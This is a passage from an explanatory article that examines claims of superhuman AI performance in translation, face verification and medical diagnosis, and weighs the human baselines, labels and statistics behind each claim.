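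Human translation from scratch had the highest average score of all 44 entries. Machine output that people had corrected came eighth, behind six systems, when passages were weighted equally, but second when documents were. The two weightings differ because a software document can contain 37 passages, while a transcript of speech counts as one passage. The averages are also not fully comparable, since those for the systems include language pairs that had no human translation.

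The paper allows a closer, though indirect, comparison. Kanojia and colleagues entered a set of machine translations chosen from the output of seven models. That set scored 5.7 points below human translation from scratch on the passages they shared. In the six language pairs with human translations, it scored about 5.3 points below the average of the six strongest systems, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (averaging the published gaps, weighted by number of passages). This puts people about half a point ahead of the strongest systems, or about 2.5 points ahead if every document counts equally. The two gaps come from partly different passages and each is uncertain by more than a point, so neither side has a clear lead.

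Speech remains harder for machines. Human translation from scratch scored 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those that came with a video or a screenshot. These figures cover different languages and shouldn't be compared directly, but Gemini's 13.9-point drop is large enough to suggest a real difference. The organisers supplied speech recognition transcripts that contained errors, and raters judged the translations against the original video.

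*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that ranked corrected machine output first and human translations made from scratch in the middle. One explanation the paper offers is that such judges give lower scores to freer translations, as the less expert raters of 2020 seem to have done.

### Languages without a human baseline

No claim of superhuman performance is possible for the ten language pairs without a human translation, which include English into Armenian, Kazakh and Belarusian. Raw ratings of the machine translations can't replace a comparison with a human one. In Kanojia and colleagues' figures, the six strongest systems averaged about 82 for Armenian and Kazakh and 69 for German. This difference can't show that machines translate better into Kazakh than into German, because the raters were different people and the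 mix of texts varied.

Automatic scores are even less reliable for these languages. When Kanojia and colleagues used two common scoring models to select the best of the available Kazakh translations, 54 of the 198 selected documents were in the wrong language, nearly all in Russian. The models had scored fluent Russian higher than correct Kazakh. For common language pairs, standard tests have become too easy. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 22 systems on a widely used Chinese–English set, and their automatic scores all fell between 87 and 95 out of 100.

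### Better than which translation

The case for superhuman translation is much stronger than it was in 2018. In 2024, professional raters who could see whole documents preferred a system's translations to a paid professional's in several language pairs. A single general-purpose model was tested in all the languages, against a different person or team in each. Agencies produced the human translations under ordinary commercial conditions, so these translations are a reasonable guide to what a customer would get. Even the Hindi translation is some evidence of this, because a customer who couldn't read Hindi would have had to trust the agency about its quality.

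But an agency's translation is a poor guide to what the best translators can do, and none of these evaluations tried to recruit them. In 2018 one professional's version had errors in 81 of 150 sentences and another's had errors in 103, so a system could beat one and lose to the other. To show that a system surpasses expert translators in general, researchers would need several independent translations of each text, by people whose skill they had checked beforehand.

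The claim is also limited because the WMT24 organisers chose texts that people without specialist knowledge could understand, which left out contracts and medical reports. WMT (2026), which describes a 2026 contest on specialist terms, calls general-purpose systems nearly human for well-resourced languages but considers scientific, technical and legal texts far from solved. In the 2025 contest, systems were nearly perfect on single sentences but much weaker at handling terms across whole documents.

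Literary translation is harder to judge. Kocmi and colleagues found it about as difficult for systems as news, but their English literary material consisted of extracts of at most 2,000 words from each of four stories on a fan-fiction site. A novel's translator has to keep a character's voice and a running joke intact over hundreds of pages, and extracts that short can't test whether a system can do that.

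## Matching faces against forensic examiners

In face verification, a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Each pair has only one correct answer, whereas a sentence can have many good translations. The system turns each face into a list of numbers, calculates a similarity score from the two lists, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The gold labels come from records of who was photographed, not from annotators' votes, so most of the labelling problems in the earlier cases don't arise. Some people do this task for a living, so researchers can compare systems with experts.

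### Crowdworkers and cropped faces

The first claims of superhuman performance on faces did not involve experts. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007, is a collection of news photographs of public figures. Its main task, which Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) called pair matching, is to decide whether two photographs show the same person.

The human baseline on LFW, about 97.5%, comes from Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*. They averaged the answers of several crowdworkers who saw only tightly cropped faces. Crowdworkers who saw the whole photograph scored about 99%. In 2014 Facebook's system scored 97.25%, which Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *DeepFace*, described as close to human level. Other systems passed 97.5% later that year, and the best systems of 2015 passed 99%. A survey of the results by Learned-Miller,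 Huang and colleagues, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, noted that accuracy on parts of the test was approaching 100%. These systems had outscored groups of untrained people, many of whom would have recognised some of the celebrities.

### Accuracy without a threshold

A cautious person who rarely answers "same" will miss many true matches, even if they can tell faces apart as well as a bolder colleague. To separate ability from caution, researchers ask people to rate how likely two photographs are to show the same person, then consider every possible threshold for counting a rating as "same". The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of same-person pairs accepted at each threshold against the share of different-person pairs accepted.

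The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Suppose someone rates two same-person pairs +3 and 0, and two different-person pairs +1 and −2. Of the four comparisons, only 0 against +1 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

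### Twenty pairs in three months

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested 184 people and four algorithms on the same 20 pairs of face images. Forensic facial examiners compare faces by a slow, rigorous procedure, and courts may use their written conclusions. Facial reviewers make quicker comparisons that give police leads. Super-recognisers have no formal training but are exceptionally good with faces. Fingerprint examiners were a control group with forensic training but no expertise in faces, and students represented the general public.

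Everyone except the students had three months to compare the pairs. Examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools, under conditions closer to the real job than those for most human baselines. They rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

| Group | People | Median AUC | Share who beat the best algorithm |
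|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 35% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 13% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 23% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | not reported |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | not reported |

The algorithms were research systems built between 2015 and 2017. The oldest scored 0.68, level with the median student, and the next scored 0.76, level with the median fingerprint examiner. One of the two from 2017 scored 0.85, between the median super-recogniser and the median reviewer. The other scored 0.96, slightly above the median examiner.

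Scores varied widely around the medians. Each of the three specialist groups had at least one member who scored below the median student, and every group except the students had at least one who made no errors. The differences between the specialist groups were not statistically significant. The best algorithm outscored 73 of the 100 specialists, so a court that picked an examiner at random could get someone much better or much worse than the algorithm.

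The AUC is calculated by comparing each of the 12 same-person pairs with each of the 8 different-person pairs, which gives 96 comparisons. The best algorithm scored the same-person pair higher in 92 of them, and the median examiner in about 89. The algorithm's four errors could all have come from one same-person pair that it scored below four different-person pairs. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.96 on so few pairs has a standard error of about 0.045, which is larger than the algorithm's lead over the median examiner. A different set of 20 pairs could easily have put the median examiner ahead.

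### How the pairs were chosen

Examiners had told Phillips and colleagues that they were willing to compare 20 pairs in three months, so each pair had to be difficult enough to be informative. The researchers started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people, taken at the University of Notre Dame during one academic year, with faces turned roughly towards the camera. They looked for pairs that had been hard for leading algorithms of 2006 and on which the better students in earlier experiments had made the most errors. They added pairs on which the 2006 algorithms had failed completely. They then chose the final pairs using the results of an earlier test in which examiners had only 30 seconds per pair.

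This procedure probably favoured the newer algorithms, because it selected pairs that students and examiners had got wrong without using any errors made by the algorithms being tested. People score worse on a test built from the mistakes of similar people, although three months would have let examiners correct some errors made in 30 seconds.

How a network compares with people depends on the pairs chosen and the time allowed. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, analysed an older test of 84 pairs using what appears to be the same 2015 network that had scored 0.68, no better than a typical student. On the older test it scored 0.947, higher than most of the 73 people, who included 27 examiners and had 30 seconds per pair.

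### One examiner and one algorithm

Forensic laboratories often have several examiners review a case. When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of four randomly chosen examiners, the median AUC reached 1.0. Three super-recognisers together reached the same score, while ten students together reached only 0.88. A panel of specialists therefore beat the best algorithm of 2017, which had beaten most of the specialists individually.

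One examiner combined with that algorithm also reached a median of 1.0. The researchers converted the algorithm's similarity scores to the human rating scale and averaged the two ratings for each pair of faces. This combination was significantly more accurate than two examiners, probably because people and algorithms make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while two examiners tend to make similar ones. Combining an examiner with the 2015 algorithm did not help.

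Seven years later, Phillips and colleagues used the same data to find out who should be paired with a machine. They found that averaging the pair's judgments helps when the two are about equally accurate and hurts when one is much worse. With the best algorithm, averaging stopped helping when the person's AUC was more than about 0.19 lower, so a person with an AUC as low as 0.77 could still improve its results.

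| Who decides | Average AUC on the 20 pairs |
|---|---|
| Each of the 184 people alone | 0.796 |
| The best algorithm alone | 0.958 |
| Every person averaged with the algorithm | 0.944 |
| People within the limit averaged with it, the algorithm alone otherwise | 0.975 |

Pairing everyone with the algorithm was slightly worse, on average, than using the algorithm alone. The selective rule did best, but the researchers had set its limit using the same 20 pairs, so the gain would probably be smaller on new pairs. To use the rule, an employer would also have to know beforehand how accurate each person was.

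Averaging independent ratings is also not how most people work with these systems. At a border, an officer typically sees the machine's answer and then makes the final decision. The 2025 paper cites experiments in which people overrode correct answers even though they knew that the machine was generally more accurate than they were. (Physicians who work with AI face a similar problem.)

### Commercial systems since 2018

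The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests commercial algorithms on millions of photographs. In 2019 it also ran them on the 20 pairs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) report in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* that some algorithms separated all the same-person pairs from all the different-person pairs. They warn that the result could change substantially with a larger or different set. The photographs were available under licence and companies rarely disclose their training data, so some of the algorithms may have been trained on them.

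Those systems had an AUC of 1, as did the best examiners, so the 20 pairs can no longer show who is better. In larger tests on images like those governments use, leading algorithms reject fewer than 1% of true matches while accepting fewer than one in a million pairs of different people, according to Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*.

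In the same paper, the researchers tested whether people can catch the errors that remain. They collected pairs of different people that four commercial algorithms would have matched, and showed them to 801 untrained volunteers along with some true matches. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches from lax security settings, where an algorithm accepts between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, and 21% of those from strict settings, where it accepts only very similar strangers.

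The volunteers caught about 80% of the algorithms' worst errors, but this doesn't show that they outperformed the algorithms, because every false match in the test was one the algorithms had made. The volunteers also accepted only 67% of the true matches, all of which the algorithms had scored above the strictest setting. These were the least similar of the true matches, so people would do better on ordinary ones. A human check can still remove many false matches, but it will also reject some true ones.

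Machines match clear, front-facing photographs of strangers better than untrained people do. In 2017 the best research algorithm was about as accurate as the typical examiner, and today's commercial systems are probably more accurate than most examiners working alone. The evidence does not show that they beat the best examiners or a panel of four, since both reached a perfect score on the 20 pairs in the 2018 study. A direct comparison would be hard to arrange because measuring an error rate of one in a million takes millions of comparisons, far more than the 20 that each examiner made.

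### Poor pictures and very large galleries

The photographs in the 2018 test came from a six-megapixel camera, whereas police often start with a frame of surveillance video. *Face Recognition*, a June talk by NIST's Grother (2026), listed very poor image quality, ageing over many years, children and injuries as the main remaining sources of error. Identical twins also still get high similarity scores. A face only 32 pixels wide can produce a high score with the wrong person, so a bad picture may lead to a false match as well as a missed one. People also do worse on poor pictures, so these failures don't show that examiners would do better.

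Police usually search a gallery of photographs for an unknown person rather than compare two pictures. No human can compete at this, because looking at 12 million faces at one a second would take over four months without sleep. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first even from a 2014 photograph in full profile, though most or all of them failed on a few difficult pictures.

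But a larger gallery contains more lookalikes. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 12 million photographs will produce about 12 false matches. Police systems often return a list of the closest faces whatever their scores, so if the wanted person isn't in the gallery, every face on the list belongs to someone else.

Choosing from such a list is difficult even for specialists. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that examiners scored 69%, super-recognisers 76% and students 46% on a test modelled on passport checks. The gap between examiners and super-recognisers was not significant. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, of which an examiner picked the ninth. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States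 had been linked to face recognition errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

A witness may not catch an algorithm's false match either. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images From*, had 104 participants memorise a face and then look for it among six photographs. In some line-ups, the "suspect" was the closest lookalike an algorithm had found. Participants picked the lookalike 8% of the time when it came from a gallery of 500 photographs and 20% when it came from one of 24,000, and police galleries can be thousands of times larger.

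### Differences between groups

An algorithm's overall error rate can hide large differences between demographic groups. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms and found that most were more accurate for some groups than for others. Grother's 2026 talk gives false match rates for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, using the same threshold for everyone. The algorithm wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

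People also tend to have more trouble telling apart faces of another race, so a difference of this kind doesn't necessarily make examiners the better choice. Twenty pairs are far too few to compare examiners with algorithms for each group, and Phillips and colleagues recommended testing both on more diverse faces.

### Giving evidence in court

An examiner who testifies has to say how strongly the photographs support a conclusion. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't measure how well an examiner does this. Someone who rated every same-person pair +3 and every different-person pair +2 would have a perfect AUC of 1 while wrongly supporting a match for every different-person pair.

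The examiners in the 2018 study did well on this too, giving the top rating of +3 to only 0.9% of the different-person pairs, or about four times in 456 judgments. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used the whole scale and agreed with each other more, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends. Two people with the same accuracy may therefore differ in how useful they are as witnesses.

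Algorithms score similarity on different scales, so a score means little until someone works out how often two different people would score as high. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken several years apart. One algorithm scored the pair 6,803.72 and another scored it 0.4118. Both were strong matches, which two different people would produce less than once in two million comparisons. Even that rate could mislead a jury if the suspect came from a search of millions of photographs, because the search picks out the most similar faces. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from putting a suspect found by face recognition in a line-up unless they have other evidence against that person.

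## Reading medical images and cases against physicians

Researchers who test face matching know who is in each photograph, but they can't look up what was wrong with a patient on the day of a chest X-ray. They get the reference answer, or gold label, by asking other doctors to read the same image, taking the diagnosis from the patient's file, or waiting to see which illness develops. Claims that AI outperforms physicians rest on all three kinds of label, and some kinds are much better evidence than others.

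### CheXNet and four radiologists

In November 2017 a team at Stanford University announced a system that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". Pranav Rajpurkar, who had led the work on SQuAD, co-led the team. Four radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labeled 420 X-rays for the team's paper, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017). The team scored the system and each radiologist against each of the other four readers, using F1, and averaged the four scores to get each reader's result.

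| Reader | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 |
| Average of the four | 0.387 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 |

CheXNet's lead over the average was statistically significant, but it beat only three of the four radiologists.

These scores measure agreement rather than accuracy. The F1 score between two readers is the same whichever of them counts as correct, so we can also use the published figures to calculate how well the radiologists agreed among themselves. The radiologists' 16 scores add up to about 6.18. The four comparisons with CheXNet account for 4 × 0.435 = 1.74 of that, and the other 12, which are between radiologists, average 4.44 / 12 = 0.37. On average, CheXNet agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with each other. It may have been better at spotting pneumonia, or its answers may only have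 been more typical, as with the sentence pairs that divide readers. The test can't distinguish these two explanations without an independent record of who had pneumonia.

Critics have also objected to the training labels. CheXNet learned from nearly 100,000 X-rays labelled by software that extracted diagnoses from written reports. The software can misread a report, and the report may reflect information that the image doesn't show. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that a history of fever and cough is a reason to write "pneumonia" instead of a vaguer term such as "infiltration", which the dataset lists as a separate finding. These problems are a reason to expect errors from CheXNet, but they don't make the comparison flawed, because the four radiologists labelled the test images by looking at them.

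The radiologists saw only one frontal view and no medical history, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view. CheXNet had no more information than they did, so the comparison was even, but it tested a narrower task than radiologists do at work.

### Sensitivity, specificity and rare diseases

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and 80 of them have cancer. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% flags 64 of them and misses 16. If the reader's specificity is 98.5%, 1.5% of the 9,920 women without cancer, or about 149, are flagged by mistake. Of the 213 women flagged, 30% have cancer.

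The same reader would look very different in a clinic where half of the patients had cancer.

| | Screening | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with cancer | 80 | 5,000 |
| Cancers found | 64 | 4,000 |
| False alarms | 149 | 75 |
| Share of flagged people who have cancer | 30% | 98% |

The screening column uses a realistic cancer rate. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of mammography studies, lists rates between 0.64% and 1.22%. Accuracy is useless as a score at such rates, because the reader above is right about 98.4% of the women, while a program that cleared everybody would be right about 99.2% and find no cancers. Small drops in specificity also add many false alarms. A fall from 98.5% to 95% would raise them from 149 to 496.

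### Mammograms judged by what happened later

For breast cancer, researchers can check a reading against what happened to the patient. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) tested a Google system using gold labels based on whether a biopsy, a laboratory examination of tissue, later confirmed cancer. Such labels, called outcome-based ground truth, avoid CheXNet's main problem because they will still be right when a radiologist and a system are both wrong.

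Compared with the decisions radiologists had made in ordinary practice, the system reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points in the United States and 1.2 in the United Kingdom, and false negatives by 9.4 and 2.7 points. In a separate test against six radiologists, the system had a higher AUC than each of them and beat their average by 11.5 points. That is a much stronger result than CheXNet's lead over the average of four radiologists who were scored against one another's labels.

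The system still missed things that people saw. AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI* describes two cancers from the study's illustrations. The system found a small irregular mass that all six radiologists missed, but it missed a dense mass that all six caught.

Outcome-based labels also have weaknesses. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after someone notices something suspicious. If a system flags a slow-growing cancer that no doctor noticed, and the cancer isn't diagnosed before the study ends, the correct answer counts as a false alarm. Other cancers develop after the scan, so even a perfect reader of the image would seem to miss them. The length of follow-up therefore affects the scores of both the system and the doctors.

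A long follow-up can also show that a scan contained signs no one was looking for. According to the American magazine Reason, a model described in the journal *Gut* by Mukherjee and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic found pancreatic cancer on abdominal scans an average of 475 days before clinicians diagnosed it. But the disease is so rare that a system for screening healthy people would need extremely high specificity to be useful.

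In British screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. McKinney and colleagues simulated a version of this process that included their system, and the second reader's workload fell by 88% without a meaningful loss of accuracy. A trial is needed to show how radiologists act when they see the system's output.

### A trial with 105,934 women

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that in the other group, a commercial AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped them detect suspicious areas. Because a radiologist read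 every scan, the trial doesn't test AI alone but compares radiologists supported by AI with pairs of radiologists working without it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reported the final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The first row of the table follows from the other figures.

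| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women (calculated) | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and required 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That reduction means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) traces both figures to earlier papers from the trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Oncology*.

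AusDoc's headline about a 12% cut in interval cancers goes further than the trial does. The 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference may be due to chance. The trial did show that AI support was not much worse. The researchers had decided beforehand that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable, and the results rule out a larger one. (Microsoft's 2018 claim of parity in translation had no such margin.)

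The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later or never. Early detection may save some of these women's lives and lead others to have treatment they didn't need, and only longer follow-up can show how many. The gain was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they started, which is somewhat reassuring. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 compared with 48.

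### Difficult scans and general models

The systems in these mammography studies do one job, but people now also upload scans to general vision-language models. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, tested such models on 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI images. Each reader saw an image and gave the single most specific diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point.

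| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four radiologists, on average | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, November 2025 | 57% |
| Four trainees, on average | 45% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3, August 2025 | 23% |

The Gemini 3.0 Pro result is the average of three runs and comes from a follow-up by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The cases Gemini solved included an appendicitis that GPT-5 had misdiagnosed as a different bowel disorder.

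The choice of cases probably helped the radiologists. Two radiologists picked them, keeping only cases of a kind both had seen in the previous five years and with one clear diagnosis visible in the image, which made cases that stump radiologists less likely to be included. The set is also deliberately unlike a normal day's work, so the scores don't measure how often people or models misread an ordinary X-ray.

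A second version of the test has 200 cases, and readers also say how confident they are in each answer. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results for 16 models. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one given with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

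A made-up example shows how the two rankings can differ. Suppose a fully confident answer earns ten points if it is right and loses ten if it is wrong, while abstaining scores zero. A model that is right on 120 cases and wrong on 80 scores 400. A radiologist who is right on 110, wrong on 30 and abstains on the other 60 scores 800. The second scoring rule is closer to what a hospital needs, because a doctor who doesn't know can ask a colleague or order another scan. Part of the models' remaining deficit under this rule comes from answering too often, and several would have scored much better if they had abstained more.

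### Written cases and an emergency department

Researchers have tested diagnostic software on written descriptions of puzzling cases since the 1950s. In December 2024, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues released a study of OpenAI's o1 models titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The version published in *Science* in April 2026, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, no longer has the word "superhuman" in its title or abstract. *Reason*'s headline "AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests" is based mainly on this study.

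Its most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. At three points in each patient's visit, o1 and two senior physicians suggested diagnoses from the text available then. Two other physicians marked the suggestions without being told whether they came from o1 or a physician, and could rarely tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom the suggestions included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

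| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The better physician trailed o1 by nine patients at triage and by two at admission. The differences were significant at the first two stages. The comparison is fair but limited, because two doctors are a small human baseline, as was the one practised labeller used for ImageNet in 2014.

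Most of the "hundreds of physicians" in the paper's abstract come from earlier studies whose cases Brodeur and colleagues reused. The largest gap was on five cases about what to do next for a patient, where o1 scored 89% and doctors using their usual reference tools scored 34%. The markers presumably knew that a model had written o1's answers, since they had no doctors' answers to mark. Generous marking is unlikely to explain a 55-point gap, but five cases are very few. On six diagnostic cases, o1 scored 97% and doctors 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. o1 was also not significantly better at naming the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss. The 2024 version of the paper nevertheless described "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment".

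Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient. These decisions often matter more than a precise diagnosis. Everyone in the study worked from text alone, although a doctor at the bedside can see a patient's distress.

### How to test for medical superintelligence

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, argues that current benchmarks are inadequate and that the field needs standard tests based on clinical tasks, in conditions as complicated as real practice, before hospitals deploy medical AI systems, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026).

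The comment's supplement lists eight comparisons between physicians and AI, including the one in *Science*, and AI scored higher in all of them. In one, 21 primary care doctors and a Google model consulted with actors playing patients. Raters judged 95% of the model's first treatment plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the doctors'. But the consultations took place by text chat, which the doctors weren't used to. In another, a system worked through the hospital records of past emergency patients and reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for ten doctors. Software had used the patients' discharge summaries to generate their side of the conversation. According to the supplement, such results "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care".

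It also describes tests that measure more than whether the diagnosis is right. One, NOHARM, uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist, and counts recommendations that could injure the patient. The 31 models tested gave advice that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Their scores on medical knowledge tests (such as the examination questions covered later) predicted their safety only moderately well. Another test presents new and conflicting information about a patient and compares how the test taker's opinion changes with the spread of answers from a panel of experts, instead of with a single reference answer.

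### The dispute over AI without doctors

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors went further than any of these studies, arguing in the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI alone is likely to outperform doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at five thinking tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They ran no new experiment but reviewed articles published since January 2024. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

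Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists much of the evidence comparing AI with physicians. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. The doctors' results appear to come from a 2025 trial in the *Nature Medicine* supplement, in which they also listed ten possible diagnoses per case. Those lists contained the right diagnosis only 44.4% of the time, so the model's lead doesn't depend on counting only first answers. In another study, of 56 hard cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

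The more controversial claim is that a supervising doctor makes a good system worse. Three of the trials in the supplement also tested doctors who had access to the model, so we can use them to check it.

| Test | Doctors | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 6 cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, 5 cases (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Lists of ten diagnoses, 302 cases (Google's PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

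Doctors using the model lost much of its advantage in two of the tests and almost none in the third. *Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (Armitage, 2025) presents the third result as evidence for teamwork, since doctors with the chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. Emanuel and his co-authors also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when they were worse. The face-matching results followed a similar pattern. So the claim is plausible wherever AI has a clear lead, but it depends on how the person and the AI work together. The *JAMA* essay itself makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

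John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), responded within days, telling Axios that merely carrying out a diagnostic test does not amount to practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In early September he gave more specific objections in an interview with *Wired*, reported in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026). He said that some of the studies were simulations and not blinded experiments, and that others contradicted the essay's conclusions, citing a February study in which most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from chatbots.

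The objection about blinding is weak because a simulation can be blinded, and several of these were. The objection about simulations is much stronger, because actors and written cases present the relevant facts in an orderly way and a frightened patient may not. The cardiologist Eric Topol made the same point when he wrote that the essay's claim "remains unproven".

Emanuel's answer, in an interview for Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, was that he and his co-authors had said so themselves. He blames the shortage of real-world studies on the lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment. That may explain the gap, but it doesn't fill it. (Both sides have something at stake. One of Emanuel's co-authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in it and in OpenAI, while the AMA represents doctors.)

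Better decisions may not make patients healthier either. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, also published in *Nature Medicine*. A language model that advised clinicians improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often as before. The trial shows why a higher score for a written plan isn't enough to conclude that patients would do better, but it doesn't test Emanuel's claim about AI alone, because the clinicians stayed in charge.

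### What has been compared so far

Researchers have compared AI with physicians at reading single images, naming a diagnosis from a written record, choosing the next test, planning treatment on paper and questioning actors by text chat. Recent systems score higher than physicians on most of the written tasks. One specialised system beat six radiologists at reading mammograms in 2020. Radiologists still outperformed general models on the hardest scans in the 2026 test, though their lead in accuracy was narrow.

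Very little of this involved AI treating patients. One exception, which Emanuel and his co-authors cite, is a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for patients whose doctors set the dose. This is good evidence for one well-defined task with a measurable target.

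None of these studies compared AI with doctors at physical examination, surgery, delivering babies or calming someone in pain. None followed patients cared for by AI alone to see whether they lived longer or had fewer complications. MASAI came closest to measuring such outcomes, but radiologists read every scan.

Doctors' own accuracy is uncertain too. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients in ordinary practice, so there is no reliable human baseline for that work. Doctors' performance may also be changing. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who had got used to AI help during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but if AI did, future systems could beat doctors by a wider margin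 without having improved.

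## Answering questions about images

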